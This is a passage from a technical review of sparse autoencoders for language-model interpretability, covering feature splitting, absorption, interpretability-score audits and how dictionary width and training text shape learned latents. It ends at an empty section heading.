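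Suppose two SAEs have the same reconstruction error, but one has 4,096 latents and an L0 of 60, while the other has 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50. The wide SAE is more efficient by L0. But naming each active latent separately takes 60 × 12 = 720 bits per input for the narrow SAE and 50 × 17 = 850 for the wide one. Encoding each active latent's strength with 8 bits brings the totals to 1,200 and 1,250, so the narrow SAE still has the shorter description. Minimising description length can therefore favour a finite width where minimising L0 alone would keep favouring wider dictionaries.

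In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that comparing SAEs by description length works only when their reconstruction is nearly equal. At a fixed width, lowering L0 normally raises reconstruction error, so description length cannot be used to pick the best L0 for that width. It also doesn't prevent latents from mixing concepts. If two concepts always occur together, using one latent for both takes fewer bits than using two, and also lowers L0.

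### Auditing interpretability scores

Researchers judge SAEs for language models by indirect scores because the true concepts are unknown. AutoInterp, for example, measures how well one language model can predict where a latent fires from another model's description of it. Mencattini and colleagues audited AutoInterp and eight other scores on existing SAEs for Gemma, using their trade-off, in which greater purity requires a higher rate or distortion. They compared pairs of SAEs in which one, the "tight" SAE, had lower L0, lower error, or both, and was higher on neither. They therefore expected the tight SAE to be more polysemantic. A score is inverted on a pair if it rates the tight SAE as purer, and a random score would be inverted half the time.

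AutoInterp was inverted on 89% of pairs of TopK SAEs and 99% of pairs of ReLU SAEs. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to classify a text, was the best score on TopK SAEs. It was inverted on 35% of those pairs, but on 71% of the ReLU pairs. Mencattini and colleagues infer that no widely used score clearly tracks polysemanticity and that AutoInterp, the most expensive, is the most misleading.

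The theorem does not justify this test because it concerns the purest SAE possible within given limits on rate and distortion. The tight SAE also satisfies the other SAE's looser limits, so the purest SAE within those limits is at least as pure as the tight one, however polysemantic the other SAE is. These SAEs were not trained for purity, and an ordinary SAE can be far less pure than its limits allow.

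A case from *Sparse but Wrong* shows that even a perfect measure of polysemanticity would fail. On the data with 50 perpendicular concepts, an SAE made from the true atoms has an L0 of 11, no error and a polysemanticity of 0. The SAE trained with an L0 of 18 has at least as much error and some mixed atoms, so the true polysemanticity is inverted on this pair.

Such pairs may well be typical. Among SAEs of the same design, width and training, a lower L0 usually brings a higher error. If one SAE has both a lower L0 and a lower error, it is probably wider or better trained, and the hedging experiments suggest that wider SAEs have purer atoms in at least one respect. A faithful score would then rate the tight SAE as purer, and the audit would count this as an inversion. AutoInterp's 89% could therefore mean that its scores are faithful, or that AutoInterp gives higher scores to the specific latents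 of wide SAEs because they are easy to describe, and the audit cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing only the best score found within each pair of limits would not repair the test, because every score would then pass. Looser limits include every SAE that the tighter limits allow, so the theorem holds for any score and cannot separate good scores from bad ones. Mencattini and colleagues describe the audit as evidence of misalignment in current evaluations, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability.

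Checking scores against known concepts is a sounder approach. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) did this with 35 SAEs trained on the *SynthSAEBench* data, and also checked how the scores behaved on SAEs for Gemma. The two scores that did badly are both computed by removing selected latents and measuring the effect on classifiers. One tests whether the damage is confined to a single class, and the other tests whether a known bias disappears. When 500 latents were removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better. The most reliable score was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets.

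The comparison with known concepts could not include AutoInterp, because it needs text to describe and the artificial vectors have none. Its scores were consistent when Chanin repeated it on the same SAE with new random seeds, but consistency doesn't show that the scores measure the right thing. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

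Even the better scores are too noisy to detect small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. On many of the scores, including standard sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best with each seed. A study that trains one SAE per setting could therefore mistake variation between seeds for an effect of width, sparsity or training text.

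## Language-model studies that vary dictionary size

Researchers can examine two of the predictions from image coding by comparing SAEs of different widths trained on the same layer of the same model. One is that larger dictionaries give sparser codes at equal error and contain new kinds of atom. The other is that many nearly identical atoms cover anything that varies continuously.

### The first account of splitting

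Bricken and colleagues were the first to describe splitting in SAEs, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The narrowest dictionary had a single base64 latent. At a width of 4,096, it had split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text, and at 16,384 it had split into many more. The split between letters and digits follows from how the tokeniser cuts text into tokens. Two digits in a row would form a single token, so the character after a one-digit token is not a digit. The latent for digits accordingly gives other digits much less support as the next token.

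The word "the" in mathematical prose splits in a similar way. The narrowest dictionary has one latent for it, which makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. The dictionary with 16,384 latents has one for "the" in machine learning, which raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which raises the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup". SAE training doesn't use the model's predictions, so these effects are independent evidence that the finer latents matter to the model. They are weaker evidence that the model has a separate variable for each case, because the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for "machine learning text" would probably make the same words more likely.

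Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which an SAE of unlimited width would return. Many of these features would lie in tight clusters, and a narrow SAE would cover each cluster with a few less specific latents. If so, the choice of width would matter little, and a narrow dictionary would summarize a wide one. But from one width to the next, some latents split and others merged, so they did not form a tree, and a latent in a wide SAE can also combine several latents from a narrow one.

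### How common a concept has to be

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three much larger SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. A latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE split into two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had latents for earthquakes near their San Francisco latents, but the smallest had nothing similar in that neighbourhood.

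To find out which concepts get a latent, the team took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each name, they gave the model a prompt that mentioned it and took the five most active latents. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the explanation picked out the concept. The team compared the results with how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data.

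In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents (those that still fire).

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | Just under 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | Just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | Just under 1 in 12 million |

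When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. They infer that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If 65% of latents died, as in their largest SAE, the dictionary would need nearly three billion latents in total. This inference extends the trend by a factor of about 80, and it applies to latents dedicated to one concept. An SAE can also represent New York City by activating "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together.

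Claude could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. They also could not tell whether the threshold depends on the SAE's training data or Claude's, because the two closely resembled each other. A rare concept might lack a latent because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training data or because Claude represents it less distinctly.

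Templeton and colleagues suggest a link with Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank. Suppose the most common concept occurs on one token in 10, the second most common on one in 20, and so on. If an SAE gives one latent to each of the N most common concepts, the rarest of them occurs once in 10N tokens. Ten times as many latents would therefore cover concepts ten times as rare, which agrees with the measurements. But with a million latents, the rarest concept would occur once in 10 million tokens, ten times less often than the measured threshold. The two would agree if each concept used ten latents on average, or if the most common concept occurred on every token. The measured threshold therefore doesn't determine how many latents represent new concepts and how many represent finer versions of old ones.

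The example also shows why splitting becomes more attractive as width grows. Doubling the number of latents from N to 2N adds N concepts, which together occur about 0.07 times per token whether N is a thousand or a million. A latent added when N is a million is therefore active a thousandth as often as one added when N is a thousand. San Francisco still occurs as often as before, so dividing it more finely can save more than coding a concept that almost never occurs.

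### Dividing latents between concepts and continuous families

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this competition into a calculation. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a continuous family, such as the points of a circle. They assume that features lie in perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature. Feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss it causes when present if it has nᵢ latents. An SAE with N latents then has to minimise

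loss = Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

For a concept that is simply present or absent, the first latent lowers L from 1 to the sparsity penalty λ, and more latents don't lower it further. If all concepts are like this, the best dictionary has one latent for each of the N most common. Templeton and colleagues observed roughly this ordering by frequency.

In a continuous family, each extra latent lowers the loss a little more. Michaud and colleagues assume that L(n) = n^(−β), where a small β means that the loss falls slowly. Adding a latent to a family that already has n then saves about pβn^(−β−1). In the best allocation this saving is the same for every family, since otherwise moving a latent from one to another would help. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the result is

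nᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

When β is greater than α, the number of latents per family falls slowly with rank, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. When β is less than α, the few most common families keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the SAE becomes, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE ten times as wide finds five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated one very common family competing with separate concepts, with α = 0.5 and β much smaller. Of 100 million latents, about 97 million tiled the family, and the SAE found only 3 million features.

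Frequencies proportional to 1/rank give α = 0, which rules out this outcome. Suppose a family appears in a tenth of inputs, and the SAE has 12 million live latents and the threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured. If the family is a circle coded with one atom at a time, as in the earlier example, its error falls as 1/n². Once the family has about 200 latents, another latent reduces error more by coding a new concept. With β = 0.05, the family would take about 35,000 latents, which is only 0.3% of the dictionary.

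Neither α nor β is known for language models. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2, by how often they fire. On a log-log plot, frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and they inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their definition the slope is −(1+α), so α would be between −0.43 and −0.26, which is in the harmless range. The slope is poor evidence either way, because tiling replaces a common feature with many rarer latents and so flattens the slope.

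Michaud and colleagues explored β by training SAEs on artificial families of points. When all the points were at a fixed distance from the centre, an SAE could use dozens of latents on a circle, and at least 10,000 on spheres of higher dimension, before the loss stopped falling. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. When the distance also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the SAE used only about 2d latents for a family in d dimensions, one for each direction along each axis, and extra latents did not lower the loss further. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, since features in models vary in strength, and call it probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling.

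This counts against the prediction about near-copies, at least for families that vary in strength. An aligned atom for each direction would still lower the L1 loss, so the limit probably comes from the encoder. Its latents also fire on nearby directions when inputs vary in length.

If an SAE tiles a family finely, many of its latents should have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE they examined, which had 262,000 latents, all of those neighbours were dead. Many of the surviving latents fired on single digits or letters, so the SAE may have begun to tile a family during training and then lost one latent of each pair. SAEs for Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, had more close neighbours, but these could be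 duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste latents by tiling families.

Days of the week show a split that resembles tiling. Bussmann and Leask report in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* that one weekday latent in an SAE with 768 latents splits into separate days in an SAE with 49,152. The wide SAE also has latents that cover several days, and the original weekday atom lies close to the average of the atoms for single days. But the days are also seven separate concepts, so this split would occur even without a continuous family. Position in a line of text would be a better test because it has no natural division into a fixed number of parts.

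### Sparser codes and new information

The prediction about larger dictionaries does better in its first half, that they need fewer active latents for the same error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4. They measured error relative to always predicting the average activation, and fitted it as a function of the width n and the number of active latents k:

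error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

By this formula, an SAE with 10,000 latents and 256 active has an error of 0.42. An SAE with 100,000 latents reaches the same error with about 35 active. The wider SAE still has the advantage when measured in bits, because naming its active latents takes about 580 bits, compared with about 3,400 for the narrower one.

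Width appears only in the first term, which shrinks as the SAE grows. With 32 active latents, the second term leaves an error of 0.20 at any width. Gao and colleagues suggest that this remaining error may come from unstructured noise in the activations. The levelling off applies only to the sizes they could train, since they note that one active latent per input would be enough in the limit of a very wide dictionary.

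Most of their other measures also improved with width, including how well single latents identify known properties of a text. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

The second half of the prediction was that wide SAEs contain some atoms that are not just finer versions of those in narrow SAEs. Bussmann and Leask tested this by moving latents between SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a procedure they call stitching. They added each latent from an SAE with 1,536 latents, one at a time, to an SAE with 768. Adding a latent should improve the narrow SAE's reconstruction if that SAE lacks the information the latent carries. If the information is already there, the reconstruction would include it twice and should get worse. They also compared each added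 latent's atom with the most similar atom in the narrow SAE.

| Cosine with the most similar narrow atom | Added latents that lower the error | Added latents that raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Bussmann and Leask call the first group novel latents and the second reconstruction latents. One novel latent responds to "make sure". The closest latent in the narrow SAE responds to words such as "suggest" and "note", and its cosine similarity with the novel latent is only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrow SAE at once lowered its error by almost 10%.

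The change in error is better evidence of novelty than the cosine alone. A latent that combined three perpendicular atoms of the narrow SAE would have a cosine of 0.58 with each, and so would count as novel by direction. But adding it would raise the error, and only 29 of the novel latents did that. The 281 similar latents that lowered the error are harder to explain. Since the L1 penalty makes activities too small, a second latent with a similar direction may partly correct them.

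Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, extended the method to a chain of SAEs from 768 to 12,288 latents. At each step they first added the novel latents, which lowered the error and raised L0. They then swapped groups of similar latents, which on average lowered both. The narrow dictionaries are therefore incomplete, because wider SAEs capture information they miss. Wider SAEs also represent more finely some of the information that narrow SAEs already capture.

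Some latents in the wide SAEs resembled several narrow latents at once, as expected from the merging that Bricken and colleagues saw. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of objects that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape needs six latents, and two activate per object. A dictionary with one latent for each combination, such as "blue square", needs nine, but only one activates per object. Sparsity therefore favours the combinations, even if the model stores colour and shape separately.

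To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and parts like these resembled latents in smaller SAEs. They conclude that latents are often not atomic, that a wider SAE is unlikely to give one correct list of units, and that researchers should choose a width to suit their task. But a meta-SAE is trained only on directions. A model could have a variable for Einstein whose direction includes these associations, and its atom would break down in the same way.

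These results show that wide SAEs contain more than finer versions of the latents in narrow ones. The "make sure" latent represents a new concept, but not a new kind of atom like the blobs and gratings in large image dictionaries. Latents for a token in one particular context are a closer counterpart to those atoms. Bricken and colleagues found that narrow dictionaries often have latents for a token or for a context, while wider ones have latents for combinations of the two, including more than a hundred for "the" in one dictionary.

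### Absorption by width and sparsity

Absorption should increase with width, because a latent for "starts with S" can only stop firing on "short" through absorption if the SAE has another latent for "short". It should also increase as the SAE is allowed fewer active latents, because saving one then matters more. Chanin and colleagues tested both predictions on Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They counted a token as absorbed if a linear probe identified its first letter correctly but none of the main latents for that letter fired. One other latent also had to align at least slightly with the probe's direction and affect the model's spelling far more than any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe identified correctly.

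The absorption rate rose with width and sparsity, as expected. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measure to both cases.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that in TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents, absorption averaged 22 to 32% over the 26 letters at an L0 of 20 to 40. At an L0 of 160 or more, it was at most 2.4% at every width tested. The theory leads us to expect this drop in a TopK SAE, where absorption helps only by freeing an active latent for something else.

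Chanin and colleagues found that latents at low L0 were precise but missed many cases. At high L0 they missed fewer, but often fired on the wrong letter. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second, though no SAE did as well as the probe. The L0 that prevents absorption may therefore be too high for accurate letter latents.

The absorption rate evidently depends on the model and layer as well as on width and L0. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 100 on several models. Absorption was 19% in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 15% in layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, and 0.7% in layer 20 of Qwen3 8B. Perhaps the rates differ because models vary in how strongly they represent a token's first letter.

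### Changing the objective

If absorption arises because it lowers the loss, changing the objective so that absorption raises the loss should reduce absorption. Three modified SAEs provide tests of this, each with a different part of the objective changed.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed the Matryoshka SAE in 2025. Its training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of nested groups of latents. Jin and colleagues trained a version with 65,536 latents, in which the two smallest groups had 2,048 and 8,192.

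Suppose the general latent ("starts with S") is in the first group and the specific one ("short") is not. Let δ again be the degree of absorption. On the word "short", the first group reconstructs only 1 − δ of the general direction, and its squared error is 1 + δ². Absorption still reduces the L1 penalty by about λδ. If the group's error has the same weight as the rest of the loss, the total is lowest near δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best degree of absorption falls from 1 to about 0.1.

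*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each specific latent to a parent and lets it fire only when the parent does. Absorption lowers L0 by leaving the parent inactive when the specific latent fires, so this constraint removes the saving. The parent could still fire weakly, so the objective also requires the upper layers of the tree to reconstruct the input without the lower ones. A Tree SAE therefore imposes the nested arrangement of latents that an ordinary L1 loss makes unstable.

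Cao and colleagues compared SAEs with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small. Tree SAEs had about as little splitting and absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and much less than TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed the activations better than either at the same L0. The better reconstruction is surprising for a more constrained dictionary, but the rule about parents also changes the encoder, so that whether one latent fires can now depend on another.

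The main drawback is that some latents die, because a latent whose parent seldom fires receives little training. In one test, 8% of the latents in one layer of the tree were dead. Periodically moving dead latents to parents with more error to correct brought the share close to zero. Cao and colleagues still list a high number of dead latents as a limitation.

A parent latent also need not represent a more general concept than its child. Cao and colleagues found a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" whose parent was a latent for times such as "today" and "morning". The political latent fired only when the time latent was weakly active, so the pair met the usual definition of a hierarchy even though their meanings were unrelated.

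C2R, short for cross-sample consistency regularization, keeps the ordinary architecture and adds a penalty on pairs of latents with similar atoms. For latent i, let j be the latent with the most similar atom, and ρ the cosine between the two atoms, or zero if it is negative. The penalty is the average over latents of

ρ² ( ‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖ )

Here ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activities over a whole batch of inputs. Suppose a concept has strength 1 on 100 inputs. A single latent that covers all 100 inputs has a norm of 10, while two latents that cover half each have norms of about 7.1, which sum to 14.1. An L1 penalty is 100 in both cases.

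The norms alone do not remove absorption. In the earlier example, where the general concept occurs alone three times as often as with the specific one, the sum of the norms is lowest at δ = 0.37. The factor ρ² removes the remaining absorption because it is zero when the atoms are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues proved that the norms counteract absorption above a certain degree, and found that 88% of the absorbing pairs in their SAEs were above it.

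They compared the methods on Gemma 2 2B at the same width and an L0 of 100, with five random seeds per method. They included OrtSAE, which penalises similar atoms directly. Fidelity in the table measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's output when it replaces the activations. It is 1 if the output does not change and 0 if the output is as bad as when the activations are set to zero.

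| SAE | Absorption | Fidelity | Average cosine with the nearest atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.9621 | 0.33 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.9597 | 0.19 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.9615 | 0.10 |
| C2R | 6.6% | 0.9628 | 0.10 |

The Matryoshka SAE absorbed about half as much as C2R here, although Jin and colleagues describe C2R as the best on absorption. It lost little fidelity, leaving about 6% more distortion in the output than BatchTopK. In layer 20 of the same model, it had slightly higher fidelity and less absorption than BatchTopK. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, by contrast, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly, so the loss of fidelity seems to depend on the activations.

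C2R did not measurably reduce fidelity at the strength Jin and colleagues chose, but it did at higher strengths. As they raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10, absorption fell steadily from 19% to 4%. Fidelity stayed at about 0.963 up to a weight of 5, then dropped to 0.952. Applying the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours reduced absorption further, to 2.6%, but fidelity fell to 0.944. Jin and colleagues warn that C2R may suppress distinct features whose directions happen to be similar.

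The steady fall in absorption supports the view that absorption results from the loss itself, and not only from training failing to find a better minimum. The fidelity scores also suggest that dictionaries with very different amounts of absorption can preserve the model's output almost equally well.

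## Language-model studies that vary the training text

Researchers choose both the width of an SAE and the text that they run through the finished model. The first prediction from image coding is that inputs common in this text should get more latents, and narrower ones. To test this, researchers train SAEs on different text while keeping the model, layer and width fixed.

### One chat model, two bodies of text

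Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on a middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on web text from the Pile, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both had the same design and settings, with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens each. The team also formatted the Pile documents as chats, so both datasets contained the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. They tested each SAE on both kinds of text.

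| Training text | Test text | L0 | Variance explained | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.962 |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.951 |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% | 0.937 |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% | 0.971 |

On chat text, the web-trained SAE leaves about 30% more variance unexplained than the chat-trained one, and it uses more latents. The ranking reverses on web text, so better training of one SAE can't explain the result. On each kind of text, the SAE trained on the other kind has a higher rate and higher distortion, as we would expect of a code fitted to its usual inputs.

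These averages don't show which concepts an SAE lacks. For that, Kissane and colleagues used a direction that can be computed without an SAE. Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues had linked this behaviour to a single direction in the activations. To find it, Kissane and colleagues took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations at the last token:

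r = average of x over harmful instructions − average of x over harmless ones

If we replace each x with its reconstruction, the SAE's constant vector cancels and the result is

r̂ = Σᵢ Δzᵢ dᵢ

where Δzᵢ is the difference in latent i's average activity between the two sets of instructions. An SAE with a latent for harmful requests should need only a few terms of this sum to come close to r.

The chat-trained SAE gave a much closer reconstruction. To measure how many latents each SAE needed, the team ranked its latents by the size of Δzᵢ, kept the top k and refitted their weights to r. The web-trained SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than one latent from the chat-trained SAE.

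The exact ratio depends partly on how the latents were ranked. The web-trained SAE's top three latents did not include the one whose atom was closest to r, so ranking by fit might have narrowed the gap. But even that atom was much further from r than the best chat-trained atom.

The latents of the two SAEs also responded to different things. Of the chat-trained SAE's top three latents, two fired at the end of harmful requests, one of them often on sexual requests, and the third fired at the end of harmless requests. In the web-trained SAE, the latent closest to r responded to harm in general, including words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often mentions harm but rarely contains harmful instructions, so a separate latent for such instructions would be of little use. This fits the first prediction, that an SAE has narrower latents for inputs that are common in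 its training text.

They also trained two SAEs on the base model, the version from before chat training, with the same tokens and chat format. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model itself with web text. The choice of text therefore mattered more than the choice between the base and chat models. But this result depends on how large each change was. Web pages and conversations differ a lot, whereas chat training may have changed this model's activations only slightly.

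These results come from one small model and one type of SAE, with a single SAE for each combination of model and text. Kissane and colleagues did not repeat the training with new random seeds, so we don't know how much of the difference in individual latents is due to chance. The amount of text is unlikely to explain the difference in reconstruction, because an SAE trained on only 100 million tokens of user instructions also reconstructed the direction better than the web-trained SAE.

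### Adding text on one topic

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes adding synthetic text about a dangerous topic in biology to an SAE's training data, a milder change than replacing all the text. The team did this because even the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to the topic. The most relevant ones covered materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general. After the change, the latents that best predicted harmful prompts on the topic responded to particular aspects of it.

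When a topic is rare, a small amount of added text can have a large effect. If the addition raises the topic's share of the training data from 0.01% to 1%, concepts within the topic become 100 times as common, while everything else becomes only about 1% rarer. A concept that occurred once in a billion tokens now occurs once in 10 million. By the frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured, it would then have a better than even chance of getting its own latent in an SAE with 12 million live latents. With the original text, the SAE would need about a billion live latents to give the concept the same chance.

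Anthropic presents the result as preliminary and does not report how much text it added or how many new latents appeared. Since the text was synthetic, some latents could also respond to its style, although Anthropic's examples concern its content.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They started with an SAE trained on OpenWebText, with 16,384 latents, for Gemma 2B. They fine-tuned one copy on 13.9 million tokens retrieved from OpenWebText, using about 9,000 tokens from physics papers as the query, and another copy on OpenWebText as a whole. At the same L0, the first copy better preserved Gemma's predictions on physics papers and on physics questions written as instructions.

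To find out whether the SAE fine-tuned on the selection also represented more concepts, they listed the ten tokens that each latent's atom makes most likely as the model's next token. They then counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. Both SAEs had the same width and an L0 of 100, but the one fine-tuned on the selection covered many more of the rare tokens, often physics terms, which supports the first prediction. However, a token on a list is only indirect evidence of a concept, because fine-tuning could shift many existing atoms slightly towards physics without giving any latent a new meaning.

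When the team retrieved the training text by keywords, the SAE worked reasonably well on the papers but poorly on the instructions. Retrieving text by meaning worked better on both. Training repeatedly on the small set of physics papers improved the results on papers but worsened them on instructions. The SAE had apparently adapted to the form of the papers as well as to their subject.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that rare inputs would count for more. In place of the average loss over N inputs, they minimised

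(1/t) log [ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(t Lᵢ) ]

where Lᵢ is the loss on input i. When t is close to 0, this is the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose nine inputs have a loss of 1 and a tenth, of a rare kind, has a loss of 3. The rare input has 10% of the weight in the ordinary average, but 86% when t = 2. For the optimiser, this is much like seeing the rare input more often. The team reports that SAEs trained this way detected concepts better and were easier to interpret, with similar effects on the model's predictions. An SAE's dictionary thus depends on how heavily the loss weights each kind of input, and the frequency of the input is only one way to set that weight.

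### SAEs for a single domain

A researcher interested only in medicine could train an SAE on medical text alone. Kissane and colleagues note that Drori had tried this approach, among others, for subjects such as biology and mathematics. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on broad text, across the range of L0.

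In their examples, medical latents responded to taste sensations, glandular fever and fractures of the femur. On the same kind of text, Gemma Scope latents responded to "often", to "a" and "an", and to forms of "get". Descriptions of the Gemma Scope latents predicted their activity about as well as descriptions of the medical ones, with F1 scores above 0.9 for both. So the latents in these examples differ mainly in what they represent, and that difference would hardly affect an interpretability score. Some latents in the medical SAE also seem to follow particular words. One fired on "prolapse" whether the text was about a heart valve or the uterus.

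The training text may not account for the medical SAEs' whole gain over the Gemma Scope SAEs, because another team trained the Gemma Scope SAEs with a different recipe. A broad SAE trained with the medical SAEs' recipe would have been a better comparison. The table from Kissane and colleagues also suggests a drawback to specialized training text, since their chat-trained SAE did worse on web text.

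O'Neill and colleagues also argue that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain needs. They fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error on it. If the map predicts the error well, the dictionary has probably missed directions it could have represented. The medical SAEs probably missed fewer such directions than Gemma Scope, because their errors were less predictable. But with the linear prediction added to the reconstruction, the medical SAEs left more of the total variance unexplained than Gemma Scope did. O'Neill and colleagues interpret the remaining error as more purely nonlinear. It could equally include features that the medical SAEs failed to learn and that a linear map cannot recover, so it only weakly supports the claim that the dictionaries are complete.

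In all of these studies, the training text determines which concepts get latents, and some suggest that latents for common text are more specific. None of them raised a topic's share of the training text in steps and counted its latents on a fixed test text, so they don't show how fast the number of latents grows with that share. The cube-root rule for a continuous range still needs such a test.

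### How much of the dictionary changes

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* measures how the training text affects the dictionary as a whole. It compares SAEs with 12,288 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. A latent counts as matched if its atom points in a similar enough direction to some atom in the other SAE. The table gives the share of matched latents when two SAEs differ in one part of their training.

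| What differs | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| Training text (five pairs of corpora) | 6–29% |
| Number of active latents (16, 32 or 64) | 33–56% |
| Type of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU) | 43–60% |
| Random seed | 55–56% |

Agreement was lowest between TinyStories, a collection of synthetic stories in simple English, and RedPajama, a broad collection of text. It was highest between RedPajama and the Pile, which is also broad, but the SAEs from that pair still shared fewer latents than any two SAEs trained on the same text.

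Different types of SAE trained on the same text agreed more closely than SAEs of the same type trained on two different texts. This supports efficient coding's fifth prediction, that the result depends more on the data than on the algorithm. It is stronger evidence than the agreement among three algorithms in the rearing study by Hunt and colleagues, although it comes from one layer of one small model.

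Several latents can match the same atom, so all the shares are somewhat too high. The comparison also needs two SAEs trained on different halves of one corpus as a control. Changing the corpus replaces every document, so without this control we can't tell whether a difference comes from the kind of text or from the particular documents.

An unmatched latent may also represent a concept that the other SAE represents too. Absorption and hedging tilt atoms by amounts that depend on which concepts occur together. If French appears mostly in contracts in one corpus and mostly in novels in another, the two "French" atoms may point in different directions even though both latents detect French. The matching rate therefore measures how much the atoms change, and may overstate how much the set of concepts changes.

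In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) proposed training SAEs on text that the model generates from only a start marker. They reasoned that such text reflects what the model has learned, while outside text may contain material the model cannot handle, which could produce spurious latents. They compared these SAEs with others trained on the Pile and on FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

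Text generated by the model is not clearly a better choice of training data than a sufficiently broad corpus. SAEs trained on generated text did best in 12 of 18 classification comparisons, and in five of seven models they had fewer latents that fired often on random sequences of tokens. Their reconstructions held up better across different test corpora than those of SAEs trained on FineWeb, but only about as well as those of SAEs trained on the Pile. When retrained with a new random seed, they reproduced fewer of their own latents than SAEs trained on the Pile did.

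### Carrying latents over to new domains

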